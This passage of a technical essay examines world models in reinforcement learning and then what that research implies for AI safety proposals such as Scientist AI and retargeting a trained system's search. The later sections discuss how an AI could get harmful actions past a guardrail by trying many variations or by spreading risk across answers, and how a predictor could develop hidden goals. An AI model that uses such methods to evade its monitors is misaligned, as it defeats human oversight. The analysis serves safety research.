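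A failed probe is also hard to interpret. The model may contain the information in a form the probe can't detect, or the researcher may be looking for the wrong quantity. In Othello, simple probes did better when researchers labeled each square "mine" or "theirs" rather than "black" or "white", although both labelings give the same board once you know whose turn it is.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) studied IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models that learn to predict Atari games, on Breakout and Pong. Simple probes could read the state of the game from both models, and interventions indicated that the models use it. For agents built on language models, *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) found that a network's activity just before an action contains information about whether the agent will soon need its memory. The paper describes this finding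 as predictive, not causal.

An agent without an explicit world model might still learn an implicit one. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) argues that a value function comes to contain such a model, and tests this by slightly altering a state and recording how the estimated value changes. This test seems too weak to support the conclusion. In a pole-balancing task, for example, if the estimate falls when the pole tilts further, the network has learned that tilted poles are bad, but it may be unable to predict where a push will move the pole.

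### How people simplify a maze

People also seem to plan with less than a full model. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that a person facing a task picks out a few relevant causes and effects, plans as if nothing else existed, and then acts in the real world. The best selection $c$ maximises

$$U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where $\pi_c$ is the plan made with that selection, $U$ is how well the plan works in the real task, and $|c|$ is the number of items selected. In a maze where every step costs one point, an obstacle is worth including if ignoring it would cost four extra steps. An obstacle in a far corner that no sensible route approaches isn't worth including. The idea resembles value-aware training.

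In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through 12 mazes, with seven obstacles per maze. Afterwards they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. The ratings tended to be higher for obstacles that were relevant according to the theory.

To test whether people simply notice whatever is near their path, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it. After each maze, participants chose which of two locations had contained an obstacle. The theory helped predict what participants remembered, even after the researchers accounted for results from two control groups. One group had looked at the same patterns for the same time without planning, and the other had followed a marked trail along an earlier participant's route. In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them,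 and participants were more likely to inspect the relevant ones.

The theory doesn't explain how people find the right selection of obstacles. The researchers computed it by making a plan for each of the 128 combinations of seven obstacles, which is far more work than planning once with the whole maze. The mazes were new and, in most versions, fully visible before people moved. The experiments therefore concern what people select for a plan, and people may know much more than they select.

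da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed these data and ran a new experiment. Relevance still predicted awareness, but attention spilled over to nearby obstacles, so people often noticed irrelevant ones beside relevant ones. A version of the theory with a "spotlight" a few squares wide fitted the ratings better. People also came closer to the ideal selection when the relevant obstacles were all on one side of the maze.

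Surprisingly, participants were faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the theory's ideal. They solved 95% of the mazes within 20 seconds, so the task may have been too easy to reveal any benefit from choosing the right details. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suspect that the layout of the mazes affected both speed and awareness. For now, there is much stronger evidence that people simplify according to the task than that simplifying in the ideal way improves their planning.

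## Does an agent with many goals need a goal-independent model?

Objective mismatch may be a problem mainly for agents with narrow goals. When an agent has a single goal, correcting many of its model's prediction errors does not increase its reward. Someone who has to cross a maze once, for example, can ignore the obstacles in its far corner. Each new goal can make more of the errors matter, just as those obstacles would matter to someone who might have to go anywhere in the maze. An agent that could pursue any goal might therefore need the accurate, general-purpose model that likelihood training aims for.

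### How more goals narrow the choice of models

Suppose a delivery robot presses the button in a faulty lift, which takes it to floor 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For the robot's first goal, the floors are worth 10, 5 and 0 points. For its second goal, floor 2 is worth 10 points and the others are worth 0. The table compares the real lift with two models of it.

| | Floor 1 | Floor 2 | Floor 3 | Value of pressing, first goal | Value of pressing, second goal |
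|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real lift | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Model A | 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 6.5 | 7 |

Both models are value equivalent to the real lift for the first goal, although each gives zero probability to a floor where the robot sometimes arrives. Infinitely many other models also give that goal a value of 6.5. Only one of them fits the second goal too, because that goal requires floor 2 to have a probability of 0.3, and the first goal is then worth 6.5 only if floor 1 has a probability of 0.5.

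Grimm and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Adding policies or value functions never enlarges the set of value-equivalent models, and with enough of both, only the true model remains, provided the model class contains it. They also calculated how fast the set shrinks when the rewards are known. In an environment with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, $m$ policies and $k$ value functions leave at most

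$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

free numbers in the model, as long as no policy or function is a mere combination of the others. The count reaches zero with $|A|$ policies and $|S|$ functions. By this formula the lift would need three functions, but two are enough because the probabilities have to add up to 1, which the formula doesn't use.

The variety of the goals therefore matters more than their number. A third goal that values the floors at 20, 10 and 0 adds nothing, because any model that is right about the first goal is also right about this one. A thousand delivery goals that all treat floors 2 and 3 alike would still allow a model that confuses those floors. And if none of the policies presses the button, the model can be completely wrong about what the button does.

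A limit on the value functions an agent can represent can also make the requirement easier to meet. If its value network can only produce combinations of 100 basic functions, a model that is right for those 100 is right for every value function the agent can represent, even in a world with a million states.

This result concerns models that are exactly right for every goal in the set, which learned models hardly ever are. For objective mismatch, it matters more whether prediction error becomes a better guide to usefulness as goals multiply. In one respect it does. If $\Delta p_i$ is the model's error in the probability of outcome $i$, and $v_i$ is the value of that outcome, the error in value is the sum of $\Delta p_i v_i$. For a single goal, the terms can cancel, as they do for model A. But if many goals assign values to the outcomes independently at random, with variance $\sigma^2$, the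 average squared error in value is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i \Delta p_i\, v_i\Big)^2\Big] = \sigma^2 \sum_i (\Delta p_i)^2$$

Only the size of the errors now matters, so the model whose probabilities have the smaller squared error is also more useful on average.

That removes only one cause of the mismatch, the capacity spent on irrelevant detail. An agent with many goals can still enter situations its data don't cover, accumulate small errors over a long rollout, or choose a plan because the model overestimates its value. These problems may even occur more often, since each new goal can lead the agent somewhere unfamiliar.

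### Recovering probabilities from an agent's choices

Some agents have no explicit model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it directly. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that sufficiently general agents can't work this way. They prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an outsider can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

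The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state fully and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can form sequences, and the agent can achieve a larger goal by completing any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

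The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is called the failure rate. An agent with $\delta = 0.2$ succeeds at least 80% as often as an ideal agent.

Suppose we want to estimate how likely a sticky door is to open when the agent pushes it, and the true probability is 0.7. We give the agent a goal that involves pushing the door ten times and can be met in two ways. If the agent presses a red button first, it succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times. If it presses a blue button first, it succeeds if the door opens more than $k$ times. We repeat this with increasing values of $k$ and note where the agent switches from blue to red. The door opens at most six times with probability 0.35 and at most seven times with probability 0.62, so an ideal agent switches at $k = 7$, and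 we estimate the probability to be about 7/10. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch anywhere from 6 to 8, so its choices give a rougher estimate.

An agent often needs only to rank its options correctly, which it can do with a very inaccurate model. These goals require a more accurate model because they turn a probability into a series of rankings. An agent that gets all the rankings right must, in effect, know the probability.

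Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat P$ of any transition probability $P$ satisfies

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

When the failure rate is small and the goals are deep, the error falls faster, in proportion to $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ plus a term in $1/n$. For the door with a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is 0.07 at depth 101, which corresponds to 50 pushes. Reducing the bound to 0.007 takes a depth of about 10,000. An agent can also compensate for a high failure rate with depth. With $\delta = 0.9$, a bound of 0.07 requires a depth of about 900.

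The bound is weak for rare events. At depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound for an event with probability 0.001 is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions at this depth without knowing whether such an event happens once in a thousand tries or never.

The researchers tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals up to depth 100, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.156 for the least experienced agents and 0.032 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Deeper goals hardly reduced the error further, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agents themselves. But these agents chose their actions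 by planning with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows only that the method can recover a model the agent already has. It doesn't show that an agent trained without one would end up with a model.

For agents that care only about the next step, however, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy doesn't limit the transition probabilities at all, even if the agent is optimal for every next-step goal. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to lead to the target states. Its choices are always consistent with a world where all actions have the same effect, because every choice is optimal there, and the probabilities in such a world could be anything. Where actions do make a difference, the agent still has to rank them correctly for every set of target states, but it can do that without knowing any of the probabilities.

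### Why the good regulator theorem proves less

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem with a similar-sounding conclusion, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows something much weaker. Under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way, and Conant and Ashby count this fixed response as a model of the environment.

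A fixed response may contain no information about the environment. Suppose the best way to steady a boat is to hold the rudder straight whatever the waves do. "Always hold the rudder straight" would count as a model of the waves, but nobody could use it to predict them. The newer theorem recovers the probability of every transition, which is enough to simulate the environment.

Some theorems in decision theory show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it held certain beliefs and maximised some utility, but those beliefs could be false. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent succeeds in the real environment, not merely that its preferences are consistent.

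### How demanding are the goals?

The proof doesn't require an agent to achieve every goal of great depth, which would be unrealistic. For each transition, it needs only about as many goals as there are values of $k$ to try. But each of these goals is complicated. With ten pushes of the door, a single goal covers all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough. Richens and colleagues had used similar goals in their experiment. For example, suppose a door opens 70% of the time, and an agent must choose between having it open ten times in a row (2.8%) and having it stay shut several times in a row. The agent should prefer two shuts (9%) to ten openings, but ten openings to three shuts (2.7%). These two choices alone place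 the door's probability of opening between about 0.70 and 0.76. With goals of this kind, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$.

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that make random choices, provided their failure rate is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to decide between two alternatives always has at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices reveal nothing.

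A further extension covers agents that can't see the full state, and it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can wander at random, because it has no deadline and will eventually visit every state. The only decision that matters is its first action, which commits it to one of the two alternatives. Cifuentes concedes that the agent needs only the relevant probability and the arithmetic to compare the alternatives. It can also achieve a goal without knowing it, because the goals refer to states it can't see. If the goals referred to observations instead, the agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

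This extension makes it clearer that each goal is a bet on the probability of one transition, so it is not very surprising that an agent that wins every bet knows the probabilities. Ordinary tasks, such as cooking a meal or repairing a machine, depend on many transitions at once and seldom on the exact probability of any one. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also be sufficient, but leave finding them to future work.

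Requiring equal success at every depth is also a problem. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent without memory can't keep its failure rate below any fixed limit on goals of every depth unless it is optimal, because small shortfalls multiply. If its chance of completing one step is 95% of the best possible, its chance of completing a goal that repeats that step 100 times is only 0.6% of the best possible. This doesn't refute the original theorem, which holds for any particular depth and failure rate. But the theorem guarantees an arbitrarily accurate model only if the agent can pursue ever deeper goals at the same failure rate, which imperfect agents without memory can't do. The proof doesn't cover agents that remember what they have already done, and most sequences of goals require some memory.

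Lu and colleagues therefore consider one transition at a time. An agent that uses websites may depend heavily on a few steps, such as logging in or submitting an order, and hardly at all on the rest. If the agent does well on goals that test a particular transition, its choices determine that probability with an error of at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

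for failure rates below one half. For the door at depth 100, the bound is about 0.007 with a failure rate of 0.01 and 0.03 with a failure rate of 0.1. The second term doesn't shrink with depth, so deeper goals can't make up for a poor success rate. In practice, the method has a more serious limitation. It checks the agent's choices against the true probability, so the tester has to know that probability already. It can confirm that an agent understands a familiar step but can't use the agent to learn about an unfamiliar one.

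This version fits real agents better, and it weakens the case for a goal-independent model. An agent that is reliable on some goals must know the transitions those goals test, but it may be completely wrong about everything else.

### Having a model and using one

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that the agent predicts anything. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. For example, an outsider could recover every transition probability from a huge table listing the best first action for every goal, but an agent that followed the table would only be looking up answers. The theorem rules out building such a table without learning, in some form, what the environment does.

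That still matters for the choice between training methods. If the policy has to contain the information anyway, leaving out an explicit model doesn't avoid the difficulty of learning it. This doesn't mean designers should train a separate network by maximum likelihood, because an agent might acquire the same information by practising many goals with reward as its only training signal. The theorem applies to what a successful agent has learned, regardless of the training method.

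The method can also miss information an agent has. If its planner searches badly, the agent may make poor choices despite having an accurate model. Probes of its internal activations might then find information that its behaviour doesn't reveal.

### What any goal might need

A model that serves any goal an agent might have doesn't need to be accurate about everything. In the theorem, serving every goal is nearly the same as being accurate about everything, because the goals can refer to any state. If the state includes the pattern of dust on the floor, some of the goals are about dust. But people may give a household robot thousands of different goals without ever caring where each speck of dust lies, and a model that predicts the dust badly can serve all those goals as well as one that predicts it accurately. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly says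 that different models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of detail, depending on what is useful.

Richens and colleagues conclude from an example that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. In a similar example, a machine's warning light and its fault always appear at the same time step. An agent can predict both from the previous state, and it can plan just as well without knowing whether the fault turns on the light or the light causes the fault. If someone removes the bulb, the agent needs to know which causes which to predict whether the fault will still occur.

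In practice, current models have trouble with new goals. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests world models on goals that combine familiar states and actions in new ways. For example, an agent might have seen a drawer and pulled other things, but never pulled the drawer. *AnyGoal* found that a diverse set of models had difficulty with these goals. The failures had several sources, including how the models represent the world, how they predict it, and the choice of metric.

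*AnyGoal* argues that a model doesn't have to be trained on every combination of state and action, which would be impossible because there are far too many. Whether a drawer opens depends on the hand and the handle, not on what is lying on the table. A model trained on enough combinations of hand and handle could predict whether a drawer will open in any kitchen, provided it has learned what pulling does rather than just what usually happens when the recorded agent is near a drawer. Vafa and colleagues' taxi networks are consistent with this, since the one trained on aimless routes handled detours far better than those trained on efficient routes.

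### The price of preparing for any goal

Theorists have calculated how much more data an agent needs if it doesn't know its goal in advance. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) divides learning into two phases. The agent first explores without receiving any reward. It then receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and must find a nearly optimal policy from the data it already has. To be sure of succeeding, it must have visited every "significant" combination of state and action often enough, meaning roughly every combination it could reach often enough to matter.

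*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares the guarantees for several methods. Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode, and $\epsilon$ the acceptable shortfall in return. Leaving out smaller terms, the number of episodes that is enough grows as

$$\frac{S^2 A H^2}{\epsilon^2} \;\text{ for any reward}, \qquad \frac{S A H^3 \log N}{\epsilon^2} \;\text{ for } N \text{ reward functions}$$

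The first formula is for the method in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020), which reduces the error in estimated value for every policy and every reward function at once. Doubling the number of states quadruples the amount of data given by the first formula but only doubles the amount given by the second.

The faulty lift helps explain the difference. A robot with one goal only needs to estimate the average value of pressing the button, but a robot that might be given any goal needs the probability of ending up at each floor. In general, each of the $S \times A$ combinations of state and action has up to $S$ possible outcomes, so there are up to $S^2 A$ probabilities to estimate.

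A model that has to work for a large but limited number of goals needs much less data than one that has to work for every possible goal. In the second formula, the data requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of reward functions, so going from a thousand to a million only doubles it. The logarithm becomes as large as $S$ only when the number of goals grows exponentially with the number of states.

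The amount of extra data an agent needs when it doesn't know the reward also depends on the structure of the environment. The $S^2$ scaling applies when each state is a separate case, so that experience in one gives no information about another. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL in Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) covers environments where known features determine both the rewards and the transitions linearly. In those environments, as its title states, learning without knowing the reward is no harder. Real environments have far too many states to treat each one separately, so any practical general-purpose model has to rely on some shared structure.

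### Dreamer 4 in Minecraft

Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3, comes close to this two-phase scheme in practice. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it the task of finding diamonds in the video game Minecraft, where players gather materials and make better and better tools. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 had to learn entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game itself. Hafner and colleagues' DreamerV3 agents had also found diamonds, but they learned by playing.

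In the first of three training phases, the model learned to compress video frames and predict the next ones from past frames and actions, with no rewards or tasks. Most of its knowledge came from the video. When the researchers supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model achieved 85% of the benefit of having them all on one measure of how closely its predictions matched the real video, and 100% on another.

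The researchers introduced task information in the second phase. They trained the same network to predict which actions a player would take for each of 20 tasks and whether the player would earn a reward, and kept training it to predict video. The task could influence the predicted actions and rewards but not the predicted frames. Otherwise, the model might have learned that a player who wants a diamond tends to find one. The researchers also trained the video predictions only on ordinary stretches of play, because the extra clips of successful play would have made the model too optimistic.

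In the third phase, the agent practised inside the model. This training changed only the small networks that choose actions and estimate value. The main network stayed frozen, so training for reward could not distort the model.

This world model isn't completely independent of goals. In the second phase, the losses for actions and rewards trained the same network that predicts the video, so they could shape what it represents. The recordings also show people pursuing goals, which determines the parts of the game the training data covers. But the model learned a lot about Minecraft before it received any task.

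The researchers tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 did better than the Gemma agent by imitating people, even before it practised in the world model. This suggests that learning to predict the video had taught it things that help with acting. Gemma 3 had trained on far more data, but the world model had trained specifically on Minecraft, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prediction. Practice in the world model improved the results further, most of all for the hardest items.

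Dreamer 4 shows that one model, trained mostly to predict, can support a range of tasks. But it's unclear whether the agent needed such a model, because the researchers didn't compare it with one of the same size trained only for the 20 tasks. These tasks are also less varied than 20 unrelated tasks would be, since the agent works through a fixed sequence of them to reach the diamond.

The model is also not accurate about everything. A person who tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes blur or turn into something else. Despite these faults, the agent made an iron pickaxe in more than a quarter of its episodes. The faults would matter much more for a goal such as remembering what is in a chest across the map.

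## What does this mean for safety proposals that separate knowledge from goals?

Dreamer 4 learned to predict Minecraft before it learned to pursue goals in the game. Some proposals for making advanced AI safe similarly assume that designers can give a system knowledge separately from its goals, or without any goals at all. Research on objective mismatch doesn't refute this assumption, but it suggests that such knowledge may be accurate on average and still unreliable for a particular use.

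The researchers behind one proposal, Scientist AI, discuss model exploitation themselves. The other links between the experiments and the proposals are inferences.

### A predictor without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an AI agent needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goals to be dangerous. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would be intelligent but have very little ability to act and no goals. Its world model generates causal theories and weights them by how simple they are and how well they fit the data. A neural network called the *inference machine* takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true. People could use the system for research, or as a *guardrail* that blocks another AI's actions when the predicted risk of harm is too high.

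LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing the idea. It states the central assumption that understanding of any depth "can be disentangled from preference over how the world unfolds". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule called *consequence invariance*. Under this rule, training may reward the predictor for explaining a fixed dataset, but never for what happens after people use its answers.

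The rule also forbids choosing between checkpoints by their errors after deployment, which removes an obvious defence against objective mismatch. In the lunar lander experiment, the usual prediction errors didn't identify the best checkpoint, but running the planner with each one did. The designers of Scientist AI would have to choose a checkpoint using the fixed data. They could still fill gaps they discover in use by adding new observations to the dataset for a later training run, but this would be slower.

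### How much a general predictor has to learn

A model that must serve any goal can need far more data than a model for one known goal, as the theory of reward-free exploration shows. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless expect Scientist AI to need less real-world data than current systems, arguing that it is much simpler to describe how the world works than to answer questions about it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network. A program that has the rules can generate as many practice games as needed to train that network. Similarly, Scientist AI would need only enough real data to identify the right theories, and could then train its inference machine on synthetic examples.

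This argument compares two ways of building a general question-answerer. It doesn't show that a general model needs less data than a model for one task. Go is also an unusually favourable example, because its rules describe the whole environment. An agent in a kitchen could know the laws of physics and still not know which drawer holds the knives. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that model-based methods have generally performed worse when the model has to be learned. They also acknowledge that researchers have so far tried the proposed inference methods only on short theories in particular domains.

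Even with a correct world model, a finite inference machine will answer some questions better than others. Bengio and colleagues expect limited computing power to favour approximate theories that work in the domains training focuses on. For large molecules, the system would rely on chemistry because calculating from quantum physics would take too much computation. What people want to know therefore affects what the system learns, even if the system has no goals of its own.

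### Important questions can count for more

The 2026 paper uses this by requiring that questions about safety account for a substantial share of the training loss. The requirement resembles value-aware training, although the paper doesn't make that comparison. It might also seem to reintroduce a preference, since the 2025 paper says a classifier has a preference if it gives one class twice the weight of another.

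Weighting a question is different from weighting one of its answers, however. Suppose the true probability of harm is 0.3. If training counts every harmful outcome twice, the best estimate under the usual log loss becomes

$$\frac{2 \times 0.3}{2 \times 0.3 + 0.7} \approx 0.46$$

If training instead counts the whole question twice, the best estimate is still 0.3. The extra weight only shifts more of a limited network's capacity toward answering this question accurately. Designers can therefore decide where accuracy matters most without rewarding the predictor for a particular answer.

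How much this helps depends on the weight. If safety questions have a share $\tau$ of the total weight, and no question can have a negative loss, then

$$J_{\text{safe}} \le \frac{J}{\tau}$$

where $J$ is the average loss over all questions and $J_{\text{safe}}$ is the average over safety questions. Suppose we measure loss in nats above the ideal predictor's. With an overall loss of 0.01 and a share of 1%, the loss on safety questions could be as high as 1, which is worse than answering "50%" every time. With a share of 20%, it can't exceed 0.05. But designers have to know in advance which questions matter, and a low average can still hide a large error on one of them.

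### When an optimiser uses the predictor

Bengio and colleagues warn that a policy trained in an overconfident world model can find "false treasures" that don't exist in reality. They propose averaging over all plausible theories. If two equally plausible theories put the risk of an action at 0% and 40%, the system reports 20% instead of relying on either theory alone. This works only if the system has found the theory that predicts the harm, and they concede that no feasible search can guarantee finding every good theory.

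A guardrail faces a similar problem when the AI it supervises looks for actions that will pass. Suppose the guardrail mistakenly approves one harmful action in a thousand. If its errors are independent, an AI that tries 1,000 harmful variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio and colleagues propose giving the guardrail extra time to reason about suspicious cases, and say it must be at least as capable as the AI it supervises. But the 2026 safety argument doesn't cover adversarial questions, or errors caused by too little data or computing power. Most of the prediction failures behind objective mismatch are errors of the latter kind.

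The argument is about a different danger, a predictor that develops hidden goals. It recognises that predictors with the same training loss can have very different effects, much like the two cart-pole models with nearly equal likelihoods and very different rewards. Bengio and colleagues group predictors by loss and prove that

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can increase that share. The proof is short, but showing that both numbers are small is difficult. The paper argues that they are but doesn't establish it in any specific case.

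Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a predictor supervises a mental-health chatbot, and the chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the predictor misjudges 100 critical messages for each of them. If each misjudgement had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They say that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real prediction errors often share a cause, as when mislabelled positions misled DINO-WM on many Wall problems. If there were a 1% chance that training left the predictor unable to recognise one kind of manipulation, and all the messages used it, the chance of 10,000 misjudgements would be about 1%.

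Such a predictor might not even count as dangerous under the theorem, whose measure of danger is what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data. This measure excludes any harm that the data give no reason to expect.

### Answering questions instead of choosing actions

One reply to these concerns is that Scientist AI answers questions and doesn't control anything, so it shouldn't be judged by the failures of planners. If nobody searches for the predictor's errors, nothing selects for the worst ones. The policy evaluation experiments support this reply, since models with higher likelihood generally estimated the returns of fixed policies better.

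Some errors also have little effect on a guardrail's decisions. The guardrail in the 2026 paper compares the predicted odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds it. If the true risks are 0.2% and 0.1%, the difference in log-odds is 0.69. If the predictor overestimates both risks tenfold, the difference is 0.70, so the guardrail would almost always make the same decision. An error in only one of the predictions could change the decision.

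But a guardrail that judges answers one at a time can miss risk that builds up across them. Suppose it allows any answer that adds less than 0.5 to the log-odds, and 50 answers each add 0.1. Together they could raise a risk of 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues point out this problem and say that designers must check the risk of the whole sequence separately.

The reply also fails if people turn the predictor into an agent. Bengio and colleagues note that someone could repeatedly ask the predictor what an agent would do to reach a goal and then carry out the answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organisation is already researching agentic extensions. Good predictions on recorded data would not be enough evidence that these extensions are safe. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational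 controls, which could catch some of the predictor's mistakes.

### Pointing a trained system at a new goal

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes changing a system's goal after it has learned one, an approach Wentworth calls "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would look inside the trained network for its concept of what they want, such as "what the user intends", and for the process it uses to search for plans. They would then set that process to pursue the concept.

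He says the method assumes that the system has a suitable concept and has developed a general-purpose search process that can work towards different targets. He thinks either assumption could be false. He also doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

Even in MuZero, whose designers built the search procedure and know where it is, reusing that procedure for a new goal would mean changing other parts of the system. The search relies on a policy prior and value estimates learned for the old goal, so the designers would have to replace both. They would probably also need to collect new data, because the model is less accurate for unfamiliar policies.

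The network may also lack a suitable concept. Beckmann and colleagues found a reliable map in the taxi network trained on random walks, but not in the one trained on shortest routes. If a narrow task doesn't require a concept, researchers may not find it in the network. Even if they do, a powerful search might exploit flaws in the concept by finding situations that strongly activate "what the user intends" but that no user would want.

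In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one reader makes a related objection using the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish searches quickly because it relies on specialised knowledge about winning. If its goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible, that knowledge would be of little use, and its tables of endgame positions would have to be recomputed.

One reply in the same discussion is that some shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives a quick estimate of the distance to the exit, and this method still works if the exit moves. MuZero seems closer to Stockfish, since much of what guides its search is specific to its goal. More general systems might have more shortcuts that don't depend on the goal.

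### Values attached to a world model

Steven Byrnes bases his AI safety proposals on a theory of the human brain. *Two subsystems*, part of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain, learns from scratch. The Steering Subsystem, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives, such as avoiding pain. In Byrnes's account, the Learning Subsystem builds a world model by correcting its prediction errors, and separately learns to estimate how good each thought or plan is according to the Steering Subsystem.

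An AI built this way would be a kind of model-based reinforcement learning agent. These proposals assume that the AI can learn concepts from prediction error while a separate signal gives those concepts value. If so, designers might be able to change what the AI values without erasing what it knows.

Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing agent shows that separating knowledge from goals can work on a simple task. But even when the model's loss leaves out reward, reward can still affect which data the agent collects. The cart-pole models in PETS did worse when the goal moved to parts of the track that the agent had seldom visited. A brain-like AI with new values might likewise seek out situations that its old values had led it to avoid, where its world model may be less accurate.

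Such an AI could keep learning from its prediction errors after the change, which is an advantage over a model that learns only what its current rewards require. The danger is greatest at first, when it acts on predictions it has never tested. Designers can't avoid this by setting the right values at the start, because they can't attach value to a concept the world model hasn't learned yet.

### Would general systems be easier to redirect?

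Many of the agents in these experiments learned one task, so they may be a poor guide to more general systems. One commenter on Wentworth's post argues that an AI too specialised to redirect to a new goal wouldn't be general, and that general systems pose most of the catastrophic risk. People take on new goals all the time. For example, another comment lists tasks from one person's job, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and getting books abroad by Christmas.

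The objector answers that even a general intelligence is better at pursuing some goals than others. People can try to build enormous cubes of iron, but they are much better at pursuing status. Similarly, an AI redirected towards human values might pursue them less competently than the goals it was trained on. This would matter more if it had to compete with AIs that nobody had redirected.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives some support to the hope that generality helps, since an agent that succeeds at enough varied goals must have learned how its environment works. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent keeps this knowledge separate from its goals, or that it has a search process anyone could redirect. The theorem also covers only what the agent's goals test, so an agent could be excellent at thousands of practical tasks without an accurate concept of what its users want.

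A direct test would be to change a capable agent's goal without letting it collect new data, then compare it with an agent trained for the new goal from the start. Repeating the test with agents trained on increasingly varied goals would show whether that variety makes them easier to redirect.
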